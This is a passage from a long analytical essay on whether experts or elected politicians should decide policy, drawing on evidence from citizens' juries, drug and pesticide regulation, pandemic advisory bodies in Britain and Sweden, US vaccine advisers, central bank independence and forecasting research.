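| Making the final decision | A vote in parliament | No clear difference | +7.5 |
| Carrying it out | A committee of all parties in parliament | +9 | +18 |

People welcomed experts before and after the decision, but on most issues they had no preference between experts and parliament for making the decision itself. The exception was Poland, where respondents preferred parliament by 8 points. Bertsou had expected people everywhere to want elected representatives to decide, but the results did not support this. People also liked having a say themselves, and across all issues a referendum made a process about 5 points more popular than a vote in parliament did.

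These results do not show that people want experts only to advise. Whoever designs a policy can shape the outcome even if parliament has the last word, as the example of Mill's drafting commission showed. Respondents may therefore have given experts more power than they realised.

Horizons' June 2026 essay *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* cites more recent research in several European democracies showing that citizens value experts' independence and credentials but disapprove of their involvement in policy when it conflicts with citizens' own interests and values. The essay also cites a 68-country study, published by Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues in 2025, as evidence that large majorities trust scientists and want them more engaged with policy. However, only a small majority in that study, 52% of 71,922 respondents, agreed that scientists should be more involved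 in policymaking.

None of these surveys asked people whether they wanted to question experts themselves. The closest evidence is an experiment, reported by Michael Neblo and colleagues in 2010, that offered Americans a chance to discuss policy with their member of Congress. People who were frustrated with ordinary politics were especially willing to take part, which suggests that some people who seem to want less politics want a different kind. A science court would in any case need only a few jurors at a time. The surveys do not show whether everyone else would trust a jury's verdict more than a committee's.

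### Time, cost and organised groups

The French convention took about nine months, but a government facing an epidemic may have only days to act. A court could still be useful in a long emergency. School closures and mask rules lasted for months or came back repeatedly, so a jury could have reviewed them after the first decision. Other kinds of scrutiny are faster. In May 2020 a group of British scientists set up Independent SAGE, an unofficial rival to the government's advisory group. They published all their advice and streamed some of their meetings online. Pamuk notes that opposition parties used the group's analyses to criticise the government and suggest alternatives.

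The convention cost more than €5 million, which is small compared with the cost of a national climate policy but far too much to spend on each of the thousands of technical decisions regulators make every year. Citizens' juries therefore suit a few large, contested questions, and someone has to choose which ones.

Organised groups could influence which questions a jury considers. Pamuk wants citizens to have more control of the agenda so that experts cannot frame the debate, but an industry association or campaign group can gather signatures more easily than unorganised citizens can. Random selection makes it hard to pack the jury, although Stern doubts that a jury would represent enough different interests and expects many jurors to arrive with their minds partly made up. Pamuk does not see jurors' prior views as a fault, since she wants them to bring their political beliefs with them.

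A lobby could have more influence through the choice of witnesses. Jen Roberts and her colleagues argue in The Loop that citizens' assemblies should choose their experts openly and pay attention to diversity. Letting jurors call their own witnesses would also help, though they can only call people they have heard of.

Critics also doubt that jurors would understand the science. When Undark asked Pamuk about people who do not know the difference between a virus and a bacterium, she agreed that a science court would need a more scientifically literate public, though not jurors with doctorates. But jurors do not have to find the weak points in an expert's case themselves, because the opposing expert has every reason to do that for them. They do have to recognise a bad answer, which is also the difficulty ministers have with their advisers, but a jury can spend days on one question and a minister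 seldom can.

The jury's verdict is only a recommendation, so its effect depends on who receives it. If a minister ignores it, voters can take that into account at the next election, but they have no such remedy against an independent central bank. Public scrutiny can improve the work of both expert advisers and expert decision-makers, but it makes the choice between them less important only if decision-makers whom voters cannot remove have some other reason to respond.

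## Do advisers end up deciding? Evidence from drugs, food safety and pandemics

Regulators of drugs, pesticides and pollutants have tried for decades to separate expert advice from decisions. They distinguish *risk assessment*, estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, from *risk management*, choosing what to do about it. If advisers end up deciding even in these fields, separation is unlikely to work in a minister's office, where people have made much less effort to maintain it.

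### The Red Book

The distinction became standard in the United States after a committee of scientists and lawyers wrote *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the National Academy of Sciences report known as the Red Book. Federal agencies had been arguing with industry about whether substances such as saccharin and formaldehyde caused cancer. Companies complained that officials who wanted to restrict a product distorted the science to justify doing so. One proposed remedy was to move risk assessment from the regulatory agencies to a central scientific body.

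The committee rejected that idea. It wanted each agency to keep the two jobs distinct in its reasoning and its documents, but it thought that scientists working far from the regulators might fail to answer the questions that regulators had. It divided risk assessment into four steps, which the National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* restates:

1. Hazard identification: can exposure to the substance make a disease more common?
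2. Dose-response assessment: how does the risk change with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of the substance do people take in?
4. Risk characterisation: given the first three answers, how much harm should the agency expect, and how uncertain is the estimate?

The second step shows why the line is hard to draw. Suppose that a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight causes tumours in an extra 20% of rats, and that people take in 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, the human risk is 0.2 × 0.01 / 100, or 2 in 100,000, which would mean 1,000 cancers in a population of 50 million. If small doses do no harm, there would be none. Scientists cannot easily test which is right, because at the human dose they would need 50,000 rats to expect even one extra tumour.

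The committee accepted that there were dozens of such gaps, where the science leaves several reasonable options and the choice among them is partly one of policy. It recommended that agencies publish guidelines on which option their scientists should use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, has usually assumed that cancer risk falls in proportion to the dose, which is the more cautious choice. The EPA reports in its history of the subject that it still applies the Red Book's principles.

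Guidelines are a better answer to the problem of inductive risk than telling scientists to be neutral. The agency still makes a value judgement, but it does so openly and before it knows which company's product the judgement will hurt. Guidelines are only a partial answer, because the agency's scientists draft much of the text, and a politician who wants to change a guideline has to understand what it does.

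### Glyphosate and the European version

The European Union (EU) went further and put the two jobs in different organisations. In the 1990s people began to die of a brain disease caught from infected beef, and many Europeans concluded that governments had played down the danger to protect farmers. In 2002 the EU set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks, with no power to approve or ban pesticides. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a decision and the member states vote on it. A proposal passes if at least 55% of the countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population, support it. If neither side reaches that majority, the Commission can decide.

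The weedkiller glyphosate has tested this arrangement. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies had asked different questions and used different evidence. The cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer, and it relied on publicly available research, including studies of products that mix glyphosate with other chemicals. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and also used manufacturers' unpublished studies. Both approaches are defensible, but a minister who saw only the conclusions would not know how much they depended on the choice of approach.

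So far this supports the critics of separation, but what the politicians did next does not. In 2016 the Commission proposed renewing glyphosate's approval for up to 15 years but could not get a majority. More than a million people signed a petition for a ban. In November 2017 the member states agreed on five years. EFSA had not changed its view of the cancer risk, so the cut from 15 years to five was political.

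At the next renewal the line was less clear. In July 2023 EFSA reported that it had found no "critical areas of concern" with glyphosate. EFSA calls a concern critical only if it affects every proposed use of a pesticide, and the same review found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses, as well as several gaps in the data. The standard reflects EU law, under which one safe use can be enough for approval, so legislators had made the value judgement and the scientists were applying it. Still, the headline finding sounded as if EFSA had found glyphosate safe, and anyone who read only that would have thought politicians had less left to decide than they did.

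The member states voted twice that autumn and reached no majority either way. France, whose president had promised in 2017 to end glyphosate use within three years, abstained. The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years, with some restrictions, and relied on EFSA's assessment to justify the decision. EFSA had no more legal power than in 2017, but its assessment carried more weight because several governments preferred not to take a side.

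### How often American drug regulators follow their advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. It can first consult a committee of outside experts, which meets in public and usually votes. The vote does not bind the FDA, so researchers can compare what the advisers recommended with what the agency did.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They were able to compare 298 votes with the FDA's later actions, and the two matched in 262 cases, or 88%. For new drugs, the results depend on how long the FDA had to act:

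| Committee's vote on a new drug | What the FDA had done after one year | What the FDA had done by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | Had not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | Had not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a committee later replaced with a second vote on the same drug.)

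The last column shows the FDA approving drugs much more often after a negative vote, but most of that increase comes from drugs approved long after the vote, when companies may have had new evidence. Of the 20 drugs approved after a negative vote, at least 12 won approval more than a year later. The typical wait was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. However, the FDA seldom called the committee back to look at any new evidence, so the advisers had no say in most of these reversals.

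An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), found more disagreement. The FDA went against the committee in 22% of 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015, and it was the stricter one in three-quarters of these disagreements. The pattern reversed when the question was whether to act against a product already on sale. Zhang told the regulatory affairs society RAPS that the FDA departed from the committee's advice in 13 of 27 such cases, and that in 12 of the 13 it failed to take a recommended safety measure within a year (*When FDA and advisory committees disagree*). Some of these may have been delays rather than refusals, since Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time, found that the FDA acted in line with 23 of 26 safety votes.

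These figures show that the FDA sometimes overrules its advisers, but not how often the advisers changed its mind. Suppose that a committee and an agency each judge 100 drugs without communicating. The evidence is clearly good for 60, clearly bad for 25 and doubtful for 15. The two bodies will agree on the 85 clear cases and, if each tosses a coin over the doubtful ones, on about half of those too. They would then agree on roughly 92% of the drugs even though neither had influenced the other.

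The FDA tends to consult committees about difficult drugs, so the real votes probably include fewer clear cases than this example does. That makes the 88% figure slightly stronger evidence of influence. But Daval and colleagues mention two explanations other than persuasion. Committees may be good at predicting what the FDA was going to do, or the FDA may organise the meeting to favour the answer it wants. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which way the agency leaned before each meeting and how often it then moved towards the vote.

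The FDA also chooses when to consult its advisory committees, so they cannot end up deciding questions it doesn't bring to them, however closely it follows their advice on others. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. A study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010, but 6% in 2021.

The FDA's handling of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, shows how much power the agency keeps. In November 2020 it asked its advisers whether the main trial was good evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, and the eleventh was undecided. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on the different grounds that it cleared deposits of a protein from the brain, which was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim,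 who later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues.

The drug committees are a favourable test for separating advice from decisions, because the FDA has its own doctors and statisticians who read the trial data. In Aghion and Tirole's model, both the adviser and the official would count as well informed. Government ministers in a pandemic were less able to assess the evidence themselves.

### Britain: "following the science"

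In an emergency the British government convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a changing group of scientists from universities, industry and government. During the Covid-19 pandemic it met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists contributed. SAGE advises on the science and does not make policy. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser and the Chief Medical Officer for England chaired the meetings and passed the group's conclusions to ministers.

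Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry into the pandemic, reports in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) that some version of the phrase "following the science" came up at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. She found that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility by implying that scientists had dictated the policy. It may also have contributed to the abuse that some of the scientists received. An expert witness on government told her that ministers had used the phrase as a "shield" for unpopular decisions.

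The phrase was also inaccurate, because ministers also weighed economic and political considerations and sometimes went against the scientists. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the government lifted most restrictions in England on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk. That autumn it imposed only weak restrictions despite warnings. Boris Johnson had met in September with scientists who dissented from the official advice, so he had alternatives to it. Ministers made these decisions, and it would be wrong to blame the advisers for them.

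In other ways the advisers had more influence than their formal role gave them. Many ministers found the material hard to follow. Patrick Vallance, the Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote in his diary that Johnson found the difference between relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Ministers also repeatedly mistook scenarios, which show what would happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts of what would happen. Nobody gave them economic advice of similar quality. SAGE had no economic counterpart, and the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, told the inquiry that it could not meaningfully estimate the overall economic cost of a lockdown.

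Politicians also influenced the scientists. John Edmunds, who helped to model the epidemic, gave evidence that his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was not clear that "such radical measures were politically acceptable". This supports Pamuk's account of why the advisers neglected lockdowns. Hallett attributes the group's slowness to the government's failure to state its aims. She concluded that the lockdown of 23 March should have started a week earlier, and cites modelling that suggests this would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July. Several other failures, including too little testing, contributed to the delay.

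The inquiry also heard a dispute about how to present disagreement. SAGE's minutes gave one agreed view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, objected that this gave ministers too few options and steered them towards one policy. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who received a range of opinions would just ask the senior advisers which one to believe. The decision would then rest on one person's view instead of a conclusion that many experts had tested.

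Van-Tam's point is a strong argument against handing raw disagreement to a busy politician, but it does not justify leaving the disagreement out. Hallett thought the consensus method had worked well on balance. For future emergencies, she wants the minutes to state how confident the group is and what is causing the uncertainty, and she wants advisers to offer a range of options. The role she describes is close to that of Pielke's honest broker.

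In Northern Ireland, the Chief Medical Officer, Michael McBride, advised the whole government while also helping to run the health department and holding responsibility for some of its policies. He told the inquiry that it felt like "trying to wear two hats". Other ministers received scientific advice through him, the department's scientific adviser or the health minister, and did not see the minutes of the local expert group. Hallett noted that these ministers had not asked for the underlying papers, and she recommended making the Chief Medical Officer's post purely advisory.

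### Sweden: an agency in the lead

In Sweden, the Public Health Agency led the pandemic response. Swedish agencies are unusually independent because the constitution forbids ministers from telling them how to apply the law in a particular case. The agency issued its own recommendations to the public, such as keeping a distance and avoiding unnecessary travel. It usually had to ask the government for binding rules, and the government issued the requested regulations with little or no delay.

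Sweden's government-appointed COVID-19 commission (2022) found that the Public Health Agency was "setting the pace" until at least November 2020 and that the government had no objection. The government had accepted the agency's assessments largely uncritically. The elected government kept much of the formal authority over disease control, but the agency had most of the effective authority. This is the clearest evidence from the pandemic for the view that advisers end up deciding.

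The agency had also made part of the decision before its advice reached ministers. It is responsible for public health in the broadest sense, so it weighed the benefits of a restriction against other harms, and its director-general had the final say. In the Red Book's terms, the agency was doing both risk assessment and a good deal of risk management. The commission thought it inappropriate for such difficult trade-offs to ultimately depend on a single official.

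The government did have a choice. In late autumn 2020 ministers banned evening alcohol sales in restaurants and limited public gatherings to eight people, without waiting for the agency to ask. Neighbouring governments had acted on their own initiative in the spring. The commission concluded that the constitution made leadership harder but did not prevent it, and criticised ministers for not demanding more from their experts. In July 2020, for example, ministers were content with three scenarios covering the whole of the following year, and they did not ask for regular updates until late November. By Kurtulmuş's test of who is in charge, the Swedish government could have been in charge much earlier, because policy changed once it wanted something different.

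The commission held the agency's director-general responsible for recommending measures that were few and late, but it found that the government could not avoid "ultimate responsibility", because "citizens can call their government, but not a government agency, to account". The commission wanted the government to lead in a future crisis and to have sources of advice other than the agency.

Neither country's death toll shows which arrangement is better. Sweden's death rate was at times among Europe's highest in spring 2020, but its excess deaths over 2020 and 2021 combined were among the lowest. The commission thought Sweden was right to rely mainly on voluntary measures but wrong to wait for firm evidence in February and March instead of acting as a precaution. Many things besides the role of experts affected the outcome, including overcrowded housing and the state of care homes.

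The two cases suggest that advisers gain control when ministers do not give them clear aims or challenge their advice. The British government had formally separate advisers but still lost some control when it could not state its aims or question what it heard. The Swedish government could have overruled its agency but mostly chose not to. In both countries, ministers would have been in a stronger position with a second source of expertise, which laws and slogans about who decides cannot provide.

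### Replacing the advisers

Politicians can also keep control by removing advisers. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, recommends which vaccines people should have and when, and the CDC decides whether to adopt the recommendations. ACIP is more powerful than most advisory bodies because Congress attached legal consequences to its votes. Those votes determine which vaccines a federal programme buys for about half of American children, and private insurers must cover vaccines that ACIP recommends and the CDC adopts.

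In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members of the committee and appointed his own. As advisers, they lacked the protection against dismissal without cause that some officials with decision-making power have. Kennedy argued that the old committee had conflicts of interest and had approved whatever the manufacturers wanted. The new members voted to weaken the recommendations for Covid-19 vaccines and for vaccinating newborn babies against hepatitis B. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children, to bring the list closer to Denmark's. Timothy Geigner writes on Techdirt's *acip* page that there was no sign that even the new committee had asked for this.

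The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the January cuts, set aside the new committee's votes and barred 13 of its members from serving. Murphy found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory committees to have balanced membership, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The government appealed only against the ruling on the 13 members, so the parts of the court order that had undone the changes to vaccine policy stayed in place. In June, however, President Trump issued an executive order that again aimed at a Danish-style list.

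The appeal had an arguable basis. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeal court's chief judge, David Barron, said that Murphy's order did not explain why the law allowed him to bar the appointees. The law professor Jonathan Turley had criticised the ruling in March, and noted in *Murphy's Law* (2026) that the Supreme Court had twice rebuked Murphy in immigration cases. Those rebukes are more relevant to Murphy's record than to whether Kennedy had appointed a balanced committee.

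Kennedy's supporters can also argue from principle that a health secretary may reject expert recommendations, because experts should only advise and Kennedy was chosen by an elected president. This would justify overruling the old committee in public, but it does much less to justify replacing it. If Kennedy had overruled the committee, its advice would have stayed on the record, and the public could have compared it with his reasons. By appointing members who agreed with him, he could present his own policy as the recommendation of an expert panel. British ministers had also attributed their decisions to scientists, but those scientists were free to give different advice.

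The takeover did not give Kennedy complete effective authority either. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, and several states formed alliances to issue recommendations without the CDC. The main association of health insurers promised that, until the end of 2026, its members would keep covering every vaccine that ACIP had recommended as of 1 September 2025. Doctors and parents could still follow the experts he had dismissed, or others like them, but families now had to decide which authority to trust.

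The courts could undo the new committee's votes but could not easily replace it with a better committee. ACIP did not meet between Murphy's order and the October hearing, and it cancelled two meetings. The government's lawyer said that Kennedy was unwilling to appoint new members in case the judge barred them too. With too few members to vote, the committee could not issue recommendations on that winter's flu vaccines.

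## Do independent experts decide better? Evidence from central banks and forecasting

Central banks are the best-studied case of experts who hold the power to decide. Most countries have one, governments control some more tightly than others, and countries measure inflation in much the same way. If politicians cannot credibly promise low inflation, then inflation should be lower in countries whose central bankers do not take orders from them.

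### The first comparisons

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. It scored each central bank from 1 (least independent) to 4 by averaging two indexes that other economists had built from the banks' statutes. A bank scored higher if the government did not choose its whole board, no government official sat on the board, its policy did not need government approval, and the government could not easily borrow from it.

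| Independence score | Countries | Average yearly inflation, 1955–88 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Germany, Switzerland | 3.1% |
| 3.5 | United States | 4.1% |
| 2.5 | Canada, Denmark, Japan, Netherlands | 5.0% |
| 2 | Australia, Belgium, Britain, France, Norway, Sweden | 5.9% |
| Below 2 | Italy, New Zealand, Spain | 7.8% |

Alesina and Summers called the correlation between central bank independence and lower inflation almost perfect. They found no such pattern for growth or unemployment. Switzerland grew slowly and unevenly with a very independent central bank, while France grew steadily with a fairly dependent one. Independence seemed to lower inflation without reducing output.

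Sixteen countries is a small sample, and it includes exceptions. Belgium scored only 2 but had the same inflation as the United States. For about half the period, most of these countries fixed their exchange rates to the dollar, which left their central banks little freedom to choose an inflation rate, however independent they were by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) lists this among the weaknesses of the early studies.

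According to the same report, the indexes combine several kinds of independence, and the bank's power to refuse to finance the government's deficit seems to drive the results. *Central Bank Laws and Monetary Policy Outcomes* (Parkin, 2012) gives figures from one of the two underlying indexes. In the 1980s, an extra point for "economic" independence, which is mostly about lending to the government, was associated with inflation 1.9 percentage points lower. Extra points for "political" independence, which covers appointments and who approves policy, had no clear effect in that decade. But a parliament can ban lending to the government with a simple law, and obeying the ban takes no expertise. So part of the correlation between independence and low inflation may be evidence for a rule rather than for letting experts decide.

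### Countries that dislike inflation

The main objection to reading the correlation as causal is that something else may cause both independence and low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s, which may have made them want a strict central bank and willing to tolerate high interest rates. Alesina and Summers raised this possibility themselves.

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, tested a version of it in which the group that dislikes inflation is the financial industry. He expected banks to lobby most effectively where they could also deal in securities or insurance, where the central bank did not supervise them, where the country was a federation and where few parties sat in parliament. He combined these four features into an index for 17 rich countries in each decade from the 1950s to the 1980s. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated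 with inflation 1.3 points lower. Once he controlled for the index, a central bank's legal independence did not help predict inflation.

This seriously weakens the early correlation but does less to weaken the case for independence itself. Posen's index is based on banking rules and constitutions rather than on people's opinions of inflation, and federal countries may have low inflation for other reasons. Posen also thought that an independent central bank was useful, provided that a powerful group would defend it when interest rates caused hardship. The theory predicts that an independent bank can bring inflation down with fewer job losses than other banks if people believe its promises, but Posen found that the losses appeared to be larger.

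### Before and after a reform

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing a country with itself before and after it changes the law. Any lasting feature of the country, such as German memories of hyperinflation, cancels out in this comparison. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, used an index that covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and records 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 that reduced it.

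They estimate that if an advanced economy moved from 0.25 to 0.75 on the index, where 1 is full independence, its yearly inflation would eventually be about 3.7 percentage points lower. In a developing country, it would be about 10 points lower. Most of the effect takes around ten years to appear, presumably because people wait to see whether the government is committed to the change. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in a working paper published by the European Central Bank in 2025, likewise found that large reforms needed ten years to have their full effect on monetary discipline.

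The estimate depends heavily on extreme cases. When Athanasopoulos and his colleagues left out years with inflation above 50%, the long-run effect in their model fell by more than half. Another difficulty is that reforms tend to follow bouts of high inflation (Romelli 2021), which might have ended anyway. The 2025 paper controls for each country's inflation over the previous four years. It also uses outside influences, such as reforms in neighbouring countries and loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to isolate changes in the law that domestic inflation did not cause. The estimated effects were as large or larger. This is somewhat reassuring, but the IMF usually also asks borrowers to cut their deficits, which lowers inflation too.

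*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that central bank independence was associated with lower inflation mainly in countries where courts, parliaments and elections placed moderate constraints on politicians. Where constraints were weak, governments could ignore the law. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, but this did little to restrain later monetary policy. Where constraints were strongest, independence had no effect because inflation was seldom very high to begin with. British inflation, for example, was already low when the Bank of England became independent. Acemoglu and his colleagues warn that these findings are correlations and that governments often adopt independence as part of a larger package of reforms. Argentina, for example, had pegged its currency to the dollar shortly before it reformed its central bank.

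They also found signs that politicians who lose control of monetary policy use the budget instead. Government spending rose in Argentina and Colombia after their central banks became independent. Delegating one decision can make the decisions that politicians keep somewhat worse, and a study that measures only inflation will miss this.

These studies make it likely that central bank independence lowers inflation, but they leave the size of the effect very uncertain. In *Central Bank Independence in the World. A New Dataset*, Garriga found that the relationship varies greatly depending on which countries are included. Parkin, who helped start this field in 1978, concluded that three decades of building indexes of independence had added only modestly to what he and Robin Bade knew then. He was more impressed by inflation targets, which seemed to lower inflation whether or not the central bank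 was independent. If he is right, some of the credit usually given to independent experts belongs to the politicians who set their targets.

### Nixon, Burns and the governor's job

The law may also be a poor guide to whether politicians leave a central bank alone. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Bill Clinton had six, while Richard Nixon had 160, including 34 with the chairman, Arthur Burns, in the second half of 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the next year's election.

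A president may also call the chairman to ask for information, so the number of contacts does not measure pressure. Drechsel therefore uses a statistical model to look for times when contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices went up, and he assumes that political pressure was the main reason for the burst of contacts in late 1971. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the next decade, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. Output and employment do not improve. People can see the pressure and come to expect more inflation.

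The model assumes that pressure raises prices at first, but the size and persistence of the rise are findings, as is the lack of any benefit. The results depend heavily on one episode in 1971, the year Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold. Drechsel got similar results when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s. His study is probably the best evidence that politicians make monetary policy worse when they pressure the experts, and it suggests that the pressure does not produce the boom they want.

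Politicians can also influence a central bank by appointing a governor who already agrees with them. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) covers 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. It rates how close each governor was to the government, using biographies, press reports and a survey of 262 economists. Legal reforms did not lead to more independent governors. Where a central bank had gained control of monetary policy, reforms meant to protect the governor from politicians were associated with more political appointments. A one-standard-deviation increase in a governor's independence was associated with inflation 0.46 points lower, though Ioannidou and colleagues stress that high inflation may lead to political appointments rather than the reverse.

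Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did something similar with America's vaccine advisers. The power to appoint matters for both expert advisers and expert decision-makers, and a statute that protects an expert's decisions does little good if the government can appoint a friend to the post.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Independent central banks then missed their targets by more than they had in decades. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022, and that October it reached 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain. All three central banks aim for 2%. In December 2021 the typical member of the Federal Reserve's committee expected inflation of 2.6% over the following year, and it was nearly 6%. The Federal Reserve did not start raising interest rates until March 2022.

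Central bankers could not have prevented all of the inflation, because the pandemic disrupted supplies, governments spent heavily and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. But many of them called the inflation temporary for most of 2021, and their independence did not correct the mistake.

Turkey shows what might have happened with less independence. Its elected president, Erdoğan, stuck to his mistaken theory that high interest rates cause inflation, and had removed one central bank governor after 16 months and the next after less than five. The bank cut its main rate from 19% to 14% in late 2021 as prices were accelerating, and official inflation passed 85% a year later. In the United States, where independent experts made a bad forecast but then reversed course, inflation was down to about 3% by the middle of 2023. Turkey is only one country and had other troubles, but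 the difference is very large.

### How well do experts predict?

All of this evidence comes from comparing central bankers who were independent of politicians with central bankers who were not. Both groups knew economics, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether expertise itself improves decisions. Christina and David Romer (2008) came closer to testing that by comparing the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's decision-makers with those of the staff who advise them. The decision-makers could see the staff's forecasts before giving their own, yet their forecasts of inflation and unemployment were less accurate and added almost nothing to the staff's.

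Over nearly two decades, Philip Tetlock collected more than 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same.

Tetlock scored the experts on whether their probabilities were right, for which the usual measure is the Brier score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

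(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Low scores are good. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an expert always says 80% and is right 60% of the time. The average score is then 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64, which is 0.28. This expert knows something, but overconfidence makes the forecasts worse than those of a person who knows nothing.

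Tetlock's experts had similar trouble, doing on average about as well as someone who gave every answer the same probability. They beat university students, but well-read people from other fields did as well as the specialists, and simply predicting that recent trends would continue worked better. About 15% of the events that the experts had called impossible happened. The worst forecasters tended to explain everything with one big idea, while the better ones drew on several and changed their minds more readily. This lends some support to Jeffrey Friedman's suspicion of dogmatic experts. But many of the questions were about events years away, and Tetlock found that forecasts were more accurate over short periods.

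Later tournaments were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence services had teams compete to forecast the answers to several hundred questions, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers, and their team won easily. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and working in teams improved it further. Most of the top 2% of forecasters in one year, whom Tetlock called "superforecasters", were still far ahead the next year, so their success was not just luck. Few of them were specialists in the subjects they forecast.

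Forecasting is a skill that people can learn, but it is different from knowing a subject, so a government that picks decision-makers by their credentials may not get good forecasters. The tournaments also did not show that anyone can forecast far ahead, because most of the questions had answers within a year.

### When to trust expert judgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who documented experts' errors, and Gary Klein, who admired firefighters' quick decisions, disagreed about intuition for years. In a joint paper in 2009, they agreed that an expert's judgement deserves trust if the field has stable patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt feedback, to learn them. Weather forecasters are the standard example. They forecast the chance of rain every day and find out the next day whether it rained, and when they say 70%, it rains about 70% of the time. A measurable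 goal also matters, because experts can't learn from a result that people can't agree on.

Central bankers are in the middle by this standard. They have a clear target and a new inflation figure every month, but a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect, and other events affect inflation in the meantime. The patterns they relied on held for decades and then failed in 2021. Their record is probably due more to having a public target that exposes mistakes than to exceptional foresight.

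Chile has used experts in a similar way for its budget. Since the early 2000s its governments have tried to limit spending to what taxes and copper would bring in if the economy and the copper price were at their long-run levels. A finance minister who wanted to spend more could overestimate those levels, so two panels of outside experts estimate them instead. The economist Jeffrey Frankel (2011) compared official forecasts in 33 countries and found that governments overestimated their budget balance three years ahead by 1.5% of national income on average. Chile's forecasts did not have this bias. The government saved much of the money from the copper boom before 2008 and spent some of it in the recession that followed.

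Chile is only one country, with an unusual source of income, and the panels cannot make a government keep to its budget, as Chile showed when it missed its target in 2024. The system probably works because the panels have a narrow job. The experts settle two numbers that politicians have a reason to distort, and politicians still decide whom to tax and what to spend the money on.

The Federal Reserve's conduct in the Great Depression is the clearest failure by expert decision-makers. Between 1929 and 1933, thousands of American banks collapsed, the amount of money in the economy fell by about a third and unemployment rose to around a quarter of the workforce. The Federal Reserve had been founded to stop banking panics and could create more money, but its officials saw low interest rates and concluded that money was already plentiful. In October 1931, they raised the New York reserve bank's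 lending rate from 1.5% to 3.5% to protect the country's gold.

In 1932, elected politicians had a better idea than the Federal Reserve. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed bought about $1 billion of government bonds that spring and summer, which put money into the economy, and it largely stopped after Congress adjourned. The economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, quoted by Ioannidou and colleagues, wrote that if Benjamin Strong, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who died in 1928, had had another year of good health, "we might have ended the depression in 1930". They may be right, but an institution that depends so heavily on one person is not a strong argument for delegation.

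Independence protected a mistaken theory from people who wanted to change it. Erdoğan's power protected his equally mistaken theory in the same way. In 2022, an agreed target helped by making the error hard to deny, and there was no such target in 1931.

### Fields without a target

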